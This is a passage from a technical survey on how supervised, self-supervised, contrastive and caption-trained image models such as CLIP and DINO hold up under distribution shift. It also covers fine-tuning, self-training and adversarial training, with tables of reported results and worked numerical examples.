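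The low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the smaller drops, though. The supervised network lost 51% of its original accuracy, while the self-supervised ones lost 24% and the autoencoders 18%. Shi and colleagues argue that in-distribution accuracy is therefore a more reliable guide to later performance for models trained without labels. This helps a developer who can't test under the new conditions, since the supervised model's original accuracy of 73.3% would lead them to expect far too much. The supervised model is still the best choice for a developer who only wants the most accurate answers on the new satellite images.

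In a workshop version of the study, *How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Daunhawer and colleagues (2022) conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust and "thus better" at handling OOD data than the other two kinds. The FMoW results don't support the inference from greater robustness to better handling of OOD data.

Shift sensitivity also has a weakness on these datasets, because its two heads are trained on very different amounts of data. On FMoW, the ordinary head was trained on about 69,000 labelled images and the retrained head on about 2,200, or roughly 36 per class. Some of the measured drop may come from the smaller training set. Training another head on 2,200 in-distribution images would show how much.

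Shi and colleagues altered both datasets to create a clear shortcut in realistic images. In the strongest version of Camelyon17, every patch from two of the hospitals is healthy and every patch from the third is cancerous, so a network can get the training labels right by recognising the hospital. The strongest version of FMoW ties each land use to one region, with all the wind farms in Asia and all the lighthouses in Oceania. A milder version of each dataset has the same number of images but half the correlation. The table gives OOD accuracy with retrained heads.

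| Training | Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | Camelyon17, correlation 1 | FMoW, correlation 0.5 | FMoW, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 85.7% | 80.9% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Autoencoder | 86.3% | 83.1% | 20.5% | 18.3% |
| Supervised | 81.5% | 73.4% | 32.3% | 25.7% |

Strengthening the cue hurt the supervised network most on both datasets. On FMoW, the supervised network lost its lead, although the final gap of 1.2 points is too small to mean much. On Camelyon17, the gap is larger, but the supervised results vary by 5 or 6 points between runs, and one self-supervised algorithm, BYOL, scored only 74.8% with the perfect cue. The effect is in the same direction as on MNIST-CIFAR but much smaller.

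### Retraining the last layer of a supervised network

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that supervised training often keeps information it doesn't need, contrary to what the MNIST-CIFAR results might suggest. Their method, deep feature reweighting, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way on all the data. They discard its last layer and train a new one on a small labelled set in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

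On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the photographs show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which adjusts the whole network to protect the worst group, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it requires group labels for every training image. Last-layer retraining requires them only for the small set.

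Kirichenko and colleagues tested more directly whether a network had learned the useful feature. They removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training set, so that water birds appeared only on water and land birds only on land. The resulting network scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when shown the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. A network trained to name the background made the opposite mistake and relied on the bird.

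However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was an easy digit, 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, was a harder digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck.

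When the easy digit predicted the label perfectly, every network scored 0% on its worst group because it relied on the digit even when the other half of the image indicated a different label. A retrained head identified the harder digits with 99% accuracy and did well on clothing but poorly on photographs. When one training image in 100 contradicted the cue, a retrained head came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions.

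As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on the easy digits alone, then trained a new head on images with both halves. With the new head, the network scored 92.5% on the harder digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on the photographs, although it had learned from none of them in its original training. A high score with a retrained head therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the feature during its original training, since general sensitivity to lines and curves may be enough. With the perfect cue, only the harder digits gave a clearly better result than this control.

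Shi and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both retrained the head, so that doesn't explain why one study recovered almost nothing and the other recovered so much. The difference comes from the data. MNIST-CIFAR has a perfect cue and a useful feature that is much harder to learn. Waterbirds has exceptions to the cue, and the networks used on it were pretrained on ImageNet. When both studies tested an easy digit beside a photograph, with no exceptions in training, they found that the supervised network had kept little or no information about the photograph. Both also found that a few exceptions change the result, at least on simple images.

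The head does help explain an older disagreement. Shah and colleagues (2020), who introduced MNIST-CIFAR, found that networks rely entirely on simple features. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Shah and colleagues considered only perfect cues and tested each network with its original head, which can hide a feature that the network represents.

Last-layer retraining has limits too. When shown images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ImageNet network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images stripped of their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on the same images gave 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains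 susceptible to spurious correlations.

The retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but the small labelled set may be harder to collect. It has to contain examples that break the cue, and a hospital where such scans are very rare would have to search for them. The developer also has to know which cue the examples should break.

### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

Training without labels can produce shortcuts of its own. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, begin with the quantity that contrastive training minimises. Let v be the representation of an image, v⁺ that of an altered copy, and vᵢ⁻ those of other images. The loss is

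ℓ = −log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / ( exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(v·vᵢ⁻/τ) ) ].

The dot product v·v⁺ measures how similar the representations of the original and its copy are. The loss falls as this similarity grows relative to the original's similarity to the other images. The developer chooses the temperature τ, and a small τ concentrates training on the images that are hardest to tell apart.

This formula does not require the network to represent every feature. If colour is enough to tell the images apart, the network can ignore shape. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under the idealised assumptions of unlimited comparison images and evenly spread features, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not it represents a given feature.

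They then tested the effect on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Across 33 networks, those with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. The temperature also affected which features the networks retained. A high temperature gave good results on colour and poor ones on shape and texture, and a low temperature did the reverse.

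In another dataset, each image was a photograph with copies of a digit printed over it. A linear head identified the object in the photograph less accurately when it used a network trained contrastively at high temperatures than when it used an untrained network. A network like this can still do well on tests where the digit gives the answer, which is known as a Clever Hans effect.

The choice of head doesn't seem to explain why Robinson and colleagues' results conflict with those of Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues say it does, because Robinson and colleagues did not train their heads on OOD data. But Trifeature contains 100 images of each combination of colour, shape and texture, and the digits on the photographs were chosen at random. The heads had therefore already learned from data without a misleading cue, which is what Shi and colleagues retrain their head to do. The missing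 features must have been absent from the representation, or at least hard to read from it.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Robinson and colleagues compared contrastive networks with one another and found that these networks lose features, while Shi and colleagues found that self-supervised networks lose fewer features than supervised ones under a perfect cue. The self-supervised score of 86.1% on MNIST-CIFAR is well above 51.5%, but it may still reflect some loss. Results on CdSprites also depended heavily on the algorithm. Retrained heads classified the shape correctly 69.2% of the time for SimSiam and 91.1% for BYOL.

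Robinson and colleagues propose a partial remedy. During training, they shift the representations to weaken whatever features the network is using to tell images apart, and train it to tell them apart both with and without the shift. This improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

### When the pretraining images are damaged

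In all these experiments, the network learned from clear images, even if their content was misleading. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning More Robust than Supervised Learning?*, tested what happens when the images themselves change, either after pretraining or before it. A longer version, *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), gives the design. It measures the share of accuracy lost,

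Δ = (accuracy on original data − accuracy on changed data) / accuracy on original data,

which makes models with different starting accuracies easier to compare.

In the first test, networks were pretrained on clean images and then classified darkened, brightened or scrambled ones. Each change was the same across a whole dataset; for example, every image might have its patches rearranged in the same order. Contrastive networks generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than supervised ones. The labelled examples used for classification were apparently altered too, so this test resembles Shi and colleagues' test with a retrained head, and the results agree.

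When the images were changed before pretraining, which method held up better depended on the kind of change. Scrambling patches and altering brightness harmed contrastive training more than supervised training. Zhong and colleagues suspect that scrambling interferes with the random crops that contrastive learning uses to make altered copies of each image, because a crop of a scrambled image no longer shows one connected part of the scene. Cropping first and scrambling afterwards restored much of the lost robustness.

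Zhong and colleagues found that unbalanced pretraining data harmed contrastive networks less than supervised ones. In one comparison, they used a balanced and an unbalanced set of about 115,000 ImageNet images each, and the unbalanced set had from 5 to 1,280 images per class. Ignoring labels plausibly helps because training without them doesn't directly reward a network for favouring common classes.

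Zhong and colleagues also measured how widely the representations of images in the same class spread out. They spread out more after contrastive training than after supervised training, which suggests that supervised training discards differences between images with the same label. Developers can reduce this loss and still use labels. When the researchers added a term to supervised training that rewards variation within each class, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 became more robust to corrupted test images.

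## Large image models trained on captions or on images alone

The controlled experiments above mostly used small or medium-sized datasets. The web has far more images, many with captions that people wrote for purposes other than training models. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, an OpenAI image model, on 400 million of these image-caption pairs.

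A caption is like a label in that a person wrote it, but nobody chose it from a fixed list of classes or checked it against a definition. Radford and colleagues point out that researchers had described four very similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

### How CLIP learns from captions

To build the dataset, Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words, phrases and names, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained two networks together, an image encoder that turns each image into a representation and a text encoder that does the same for each caption.

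Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. Let uᵢ be the representation of image i and wⱼ that of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The algorithm computes a similarity score for every possible combination of image and caption,

sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·wⱼ / τ,

where τ is the temperature, which CLIP learns during training. Only N of these N² combinations are real pairs. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

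The first logarithm measures how well the scores pick out the right caption for image i, and the second how well they pick out the right image for caption i. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of real pairs relative to those of mismatched pairs.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs and τ is 0.07, its starting value in CLIP. If an image's similarity, before dividing by τ, is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other, the right caption gets a probability of 81%, and the image adds 0.21 to the sum. If training moves the similarities to 0.4 and 0.1, the probability rises to 99% and the image adds only 0.01.

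This is the same kind of loss as SimCLR's, with a caption in place of an altered copy of the image. The captions therefore influence which features the image encoder learns. If captions often mention a dog's breed, for example, an encoder that represents the breed makes it easier to match images with their captions.

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to write out each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words regardless of order. Training the simpler model to match images with captions instead made it about four times more efficient.

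CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The developer writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the captions into representations. CLIP then picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The encoded captions act as a linear head built from class names instead of labelled images.

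The wording of the prompt matters because class names can be ambiguous. A "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Adding "A photo of a" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of ImageNet's labels.

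### Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet

CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven datasets that share classes with ImageNet but contain different kinds of images, such as sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and photographs of objects from unusual angles. ResNet-101, a supervised ImageNet network, made on average five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's validation images. The CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%.

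Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that on ImageNetV2 alone, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points and CLIP loses 6. CLIP's smaller loss was a large improvement by the standards of the time. NoisyStudent, trained on 300 million extra images, had beaten the trend on this test by only 1.1 points.

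Part of this lead may come from measuring CLIP's baseline on ImageNet, which it did not train on, but CLIP also leads in plain accuracy. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored 10.8 points higher on shifted versions of ImageNet than a self-supervised model that had used all of ImageNet's labels.

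The gains depend on the kind of image. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Singh and colleagues measured 51.6% accuracy on Camelyon17 tumour slides from a new hospital, which is close to guessing.

### Where the robustness came from

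Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit cues that work only on ImageNet because it never trains on ImageNet. However, CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its use of captions, its loss, and the number and variety of its training images. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

Researchers added captions to ImageNet by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. The class name appeared in 94% of these texts. Using the same images, they trained some models on the captions with CLIP's loss and others on the class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same trend as other ImageNet models, so the captions brought no effective robustness. The models trained on captions were also less accurate on ImageNet, at 31.5% against 48.7% for those trained on labels.

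To check whether half a million captions were too few to show the benefit of language, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Next, they kept a varied set of web images and removed the captions from pretraining. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned photographs from Flickr, and a network that SimCLR had pretrained on the images alone. To fine-tune it, they took the 11% of photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet class and used that class as the label. The result came close to a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions:

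| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR on images, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The other explanations did no better. SimCLR, SimSiam and a third contrastive method had little or no effective robustness when pretrained on ImageNet images. Rewording CLIP's class descriptions could raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the predictions has the same effect. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already found that the number of images alone makes no difference.

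Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's training images explain nearly all of its robustness. Training without labels on ImageNet therefore gives little protection against these shifts, at least with an ordinary linear head. Captions help indirectly because they let developers train on much more varied images than they could afford to label.

Their experiments don't identify which property of the images matters. One possible explanation is that a huge web collection includes pictures very much like the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests this by removing every training image more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models with matching performance, so close matches to the test images don't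 explain the result. However, the remaining data may have included many other sketches and paintings, and familiarity with those styles could still help.

### Concepts that appear rarely in captions

A varied collection can still contain very few examples of some things. When Fang and colleagues searched the YFCC-15M captions for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found no usable photographs for 47 classes, one for the least common of the rest, and 280,351 for the most common.

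Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data. If a concept appears n times, this log-linear relation is

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ n,

where a and b come from fitting a line to the results. A concept seen ten times less often then loses b points, however common it was to begin with.

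In a hypothetical case with b = 8, a concept with 100,000 images has 80% accuracy, one with 10,000 has 72%, and one with 1,000 has 64%. Raising the rarest to 72% would take 9,000 more images, and raising it to 80% would take 99,000. Making the whole dataset ten times larger would add 8 points to each concept and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Accuracy has to level off before 100%, but the trend suggests that collecting more of the same web data improves accuracy on rare concepts slowly.

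CLIP's results vary widely between subjects. Radford and colleagues compared its zero-shot accuracy with that of a linear classifier trained on features from a supervised ResNet-50. CLIP was more than 20 points ahead at identifying types of car and food, but more than 10 points behind at identifying types of flower and aircraft. They suspect the differences are mostly due to how much relevant material each model's pretraining data contained.

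"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also estimates how many labelled images per class a linear head on CLIP's representations would need to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The median across datasets was 5.4, with a range of less than one to 184. On flowers and one set of satellite photographs, a linear head trained on one labelled image per class was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, which relies on class names.

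A fixed list of labels can cause a different problem by grouping unlike things in one class. ImageNet has one class for all street signs, so training on its labels doesn't directly reward a supervised network for telling a speed limit sign from a stop sign. On German traffic signs, a linear head trained on CLIP's representations scored 14.7 points higher than one trained on NoisyStudent's. Radford and colleagues think ImageNet's single class may have led the supervised network to discard the differences between signs.

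### Models trained on images alone

Some large models are trained on images alone. DINO trains a "student" network on several crops of a photograph, some of them small, to match the representation that a "teacher" network gives to a larger view. Its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, also learn from unlabelled images. Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide parts of an image and learn to fill them in.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models with several kinds of pretraining handle gradual shifts in images. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then added snow, fog, a cartoon style or one of 11 other changes at increasing strengths. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the original class, leaving 192,168 images.

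They measured how much a model's error rate rose as the change grew stronger, then divided this by the rise for AlexNet, a much older network. A lower score means a smaller loss of accuracy. All the models below share a basic network design and sorted images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Pretraining | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 0.926 |
| MAE, ImageNet images | 0.732 |
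| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive), ImageNet images | 0.669 |
| DINO, ImageNet images | 0.636 |
| DeiT3, supervised on ImageNet with a newer training recipe | 0.610 |

DINO and MoCo v3, pretrained only on the 1,000-class set, did better than supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection from which that set comes. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than extra labelled data does.

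DeiT3's result weakens this conclusion. DeiT3 used labels and the smaller dataset, yet lost less accuracy than any self-supervised model in the table. Changing the supervised training recipe reduced the relative error by 0.316, slightly more than replacing the older recipe with DINO did. A fair comparison requires equally modern training recipes for supervised and self-supervised models.

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) drew on more than 1,500 training runs and produced a different ranking. For classification under distribution shift, the two best models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels, and a CLIP model came third. Self-supervised models did better than supervised ones when their pretraining datasets were similar in size. But among models with the same plain transformer design, supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k beat self-supervised pretraining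 on the smaller ImageNet.

Goldblum and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on shifted images, so a strong model could rank high even if the shift reduced its accuracy a lot. Dünkel and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, so a model with modest accuracy could score well. The test images also differed, since Goldblum and colleagues mostly used real photographs, sketches and artworks. The accuracy ranking is more useful to a developer who wants the most correct answers, while one who worries about sudden failures has reason to look at both measures.

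Goldblum and colleagues also found that supervised pretraining gave worse resistance to adversarial examples than self-supervised pretraining for every network design they could compare. Self-supervised pretraining usually gave worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. That is a disadvantage if the system uses low confidence to decide when to ask a person.

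Models that learn by generating or filling in images did comparatively badly in the same study, even though one of them, Stable Diffusion, was trained on a large dataset. Dünkel and colleagues also tested a classifier built from an ImageNet-trained image generator on snow and cartoon styles. Its accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for a supervised transformer and 5 for MAE. MAE learns by filling in images, so its smaller drop shows that this kind of training doesn't always produce a fragile classifier.

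In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison on inputs quite unlike ordinary photographs. They adapted a supervised transformer and DINOv3 to recognise activities such as walking and sitting down from radar signals, shown as images of speed over time. They used one radar dataset for this, then tested the models on another with different equipment, people and surroundings. Each model also got ten labelled examples per activity from the new dataset.

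With the same adaptation method, DINOv3 reached 66.9% and the supervised transformer 58.2%. The gap was smaller when only people's direction of movement changed, at 83.6% against 81.2%. Without adaptation, the supervised model was slightly ahead on older people, at 66.3% against 64.7%. The two models had also learned from different images, so training without labels may explain only part of DINOv3's advantage. Chelouche and colleagues mention a similar result for DINOv2, whose representations worked better than supervised ones when the dataset changed in Wi-Fi sensing.

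### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

A pretrained model usually needs some adaptation to do a particular task well, and this can reduce its robustness. Radford and colleagues trained a new linear head on CLIP's representations using all of ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted versions fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches. The only shifted version with a clear gain was ImageNetV2, whose makers followed ImageNet's original procedure.

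Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared in this experiment. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the change came entirely from the head. The head probably learned to rely on cues that work better on ImageNet than elsewhere, much as the ordinary heads on MNIST-CIFAR relied on the digit. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that a range of other CLIP models lost less, keeping significant effective robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

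Fine-tuning the whole network adds another risk, which Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A simple network shows how it happens. Let a matrix B turn an input x into the representation Bx, and let a head v turn that into the answer v·Bx. If the correct answer is y and the loss is the squared error (v·Bx − y)², one training step of size η changes B by

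ΔB = −2η (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

For another input z, the representation therefore changes by

ΔB z = −2η (v·Bx − y)(x·z) v.

When z has nothing in common with the training input x, x·z is zero and training on x leaves z's representation unchanged. Training changes the representations of the training inputs, and the head adjusts to the change. The head may then give the wrong output for z, even though z's original representation was good.

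The damage depends on the error v·Bx − y. A new head usually starts with random values, so the error is large at first, and training changes B a lot to compensate. Kumar and colleagues reduce this by freezing B and training the head first, then fine-tuning everything. The error is smaller by the second stage, so B changes less.

The radar experiment shows how severe the loss can be. Chelouche and colleagues compared three versions of DINOv3: one frozen, one fine-tuned in full, and one with small adapters. An adapter leaves most of each weight matrix fixed and trains a small additional part, in this case about 3% of the model's parameters. After adaptation, they froze each model and trained a new head on ten examples per activity from the new conditions.

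| DINOv3 | Older people | New direction of movement | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 64.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned in full | 82.1% | 81.4% | 30.9% |
| Small adapters | 77.5% | 83.6% | 66.9% |

On the new dataset, full fine-tuning cut accuracy by more than half. Always guessing the most common activity would have scored 29.4%. Every model had a new head, so an outdated head can't explain the drop. The fine-tuned representation must have lost useful information or made it hard to extract. But freezing the model worked poorly when people moved in a new direction, because its original representation did not separate the activities well. Full fine-tuning was best for the mildest shift, from younger to older people.

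Training the head first does not always help either. Singh and colleagues tried it on MSN, a self-supervised model that learns to match masked and unmasked views of an image. With all the labels available, it raised accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17 by 7.5 points. It made almost no difference on shifted versions of ImageNet (−0.6 points) or on iWildCam (−0.2), a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras in different places.

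Another method, WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of the fine-tuned model with those of the original zero-shot model. Singh and colleagues tested WiSE-FT and head-first training on CLIP, and compared the results with MSN using neither method. On iWildCam, head-first training left CLIP 6.1 points below MSN on new cameras, while WiSE-FT put it 4.8 points above. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the gains were 13.8 points for head-first training and 16.4 for WiSE-FT.

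### When only a few labels are available

Singh and colleagues also tested models with much smaller labelled sets, using 1 to about 13 images per class for ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images for iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 for Camelyon17. They froze each pretrained model and trained only a classifier on top. The table gives accuracy on ordinary inputs, then on shifted ones, both averaged over three sizes of labelled set. The zero-shot row uses no labelled images.

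| Model | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9% / 57.4% | 9.7% / 16.8% | 50.5% / 51.6% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 50.8% / 27.5% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% |
| DINO | 56.7% / 22.0% | 27.4% / 19.8% | 86.9% / 84.3% |
| MSN | 61.4% / 22.8% | 24.8% / 19.7% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| Supervised, ImageNet | – | 22.3% / 18.6% | 83.4% / 83.2% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | – | 16.8% / 16.9% | 85.2% / 81.1% |

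On ImageNet, CLIP did far better with no labelled images than with a few. A class name refers to a concept that appeared many times in CLIP's training data, while a classifier trained on a few photographs has only those examples to learn the class from. On the tumour slides, class names were nearly useless, and training a classifier on labelled images raised CLIP's accuracy at the new hospital by about 26 points, averaged over the three sizes of labelled set.

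DINO was the most accurate model on shifted images from iWildCam and Camelyon17, but it led the supervised ImageNet model by only about 1 point on each. The choice of self-supervised algorithm made a bigger difference. With a smaller network, DINO scored 85.1% on images from Camelyon17's new hospital, while MSN scored 75.7%. The supervised ImageNet-21k model was less accurate on the shifted images than the one trained on the smaller ImageNet, so the advantage that Goldblum and colleagues found for the larger labelled set did not appear here.

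People seem to use a few labelled examples differently from CLIP. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog, and let them answer "I don't know". Their average accuracy was 54% without examples and 76% after seeing one photograph of each breed. Almost all the improvement came on images they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% without any examples. Across a range of other datasets, however, a classifier trained on CLIP's representations needed about four labelled images per class to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

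## Adding unlabelled data to a labelled set

CLIP and DINO learned from large general collections before developers adapted them to particular tasks. Developers often also have unlabelled data from the task itself. A hospital that wants a tumour detector already has thousands of slides, even if no pathologist has marked the tumours on them. If a model could learn from those slides, the hospital might avoid most of the labelling.

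### Self-training step by step

In self-training, a model supplies the missing labels:

1. Train a model, called the teacher, on the labelled examples.
2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled examples and keep its answers as pseudo-labels.
3. Train another model, called the student, on both sets.
4. If further rounds seem worthwhile, make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

The student minimises

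L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + w Σⱼ ℓ(θ; uⱼ, ŷⱼ),

where θ stands for the student's parameters and ℓ is the loss on one example. Each xᵢ is an input with a human label yᵢ, and each uⱼ is an unlabelled input with a pseudo-label ŷⱼ. The developer chooses the weight w, and a low value limits the harm from wrong pseudo-labels.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested three versions of this method in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. One of them, Pseudo-Label (2013), uses the same model as both teacher and student. For each batch of images, the model assigns pseudo-labels with its current parameters and immediately trains on them.

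FixMatch, from 2020, also renews its pseudo-labels with every batch, but it makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. It takes the pseudo-label from the lightly altered copy and trains the model to predict the same label for the heavily altered one.

Noisy Student, also from 2020, uses light and heavy alterations too, but its teacher and student are separate models. The teacher finishes training before it assigns any pseudo-labels, and the student trains to completion on those labels before they are replaced. This takes longer, but the labels never come from a half-trained model.

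### How early errors grow

A hypothetical tumour detector judges a patch of tissue only by its darkness. It sets the boundary halfway between the average darkness of its healthy examples and that of its tumour examples. The labelled set has 100 healthy patches with a darkness of 2 and 100 tumour patches with a darkness of 6, so the boundary is 4.

Suppose the developer adds 250 unlabelled patches from a new hospital that uses a darker stain. All 250 are healthy, but 200 have a darkness of 4.2 and 50 have a darkness of 3.8. The teacher labels the 200 darker patches as tumours, which lowers the tumour average from 6 to 4.8. It labels the other 50 as healthy, which raises the healthy average from 2 to 2.6. The student's boundary is therefore 3.7, and it classifies all 250 patches as tumours. Another round lowers the boundary to about 3.3.

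Now suppose the stain is slightly lighter, so that 200 patches have a darkness of 3.8 and only 50 have a darkness of 4.2.

| New hospital's patches | Teacher's boundary | Teacher's errors | Student's boundary | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 4.2 | 4.0 | 200 of 250 | 3.7 | 250 of 250 |
| Mostly 3.8 | 4.0 | 50 of 250 | 4.3 | 0 of 250 |

The same procedure removes every error in one case and makes every answer wrong in the other. The student changes 50 of the teacher's answers in both cases, so a developer without labels from the new hospital can't tell which has happened.

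### Why resisting attacks takes more data

Self-training has done well on deliberately altered images. The aim is high robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever change an attacker makes within a set limit. Researchers can't try every change, so they usually run strong attacks and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

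The standard defence is adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of E[ max ℓ(θ; x′, y) ],

where the maximum covers every altered image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in any pixel. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the model to classify the changed image correctly.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images without an attack. The network was evidently large enough to resist attacks on its training images, so Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the training set was too small.

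They studied the question in a simple mathematical model. Each example is a list of d numbers,

x = yθ* + noise,

where the label y is +1 or −1 and the entries of θ* have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^¼. One entry alone says almost nothing about the label, but thousands together identify it.

A simple classifier averages yx over n labelled examples, where x is the input and y is its label (+1 or −1), to get weights w. It then predicts the sign of w·x for a new input. The prediction is correct when the score y(w·x) is positive. An attacker who can change each entry of x by up to ε can lower that score by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|.

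Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, with every entry of θ* equal to +1 or −1. After one labelled example, new examples score about 10,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. However, w is mostly noise, and its entries have an average size of about 4.1, so the attacker can subtract 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 10,200, from each score. This makes more than half the answers wrong. Averaging 25 labelled examples reduces the noise in w fivefold and the average size of its entries to about 1.2. The attack then subtracts only about 2,900, and nearly all the answers stay correct.

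More generally, the noise in w falls as σ/√n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds some multiple of ε²σ², which is a multiple of ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^¼. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 1% error without an attack. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than some multiple of ε²√d / log d examples. The number of examples needed under attack therefore grows with the length of the list, even though the ordinary task gets no harder.

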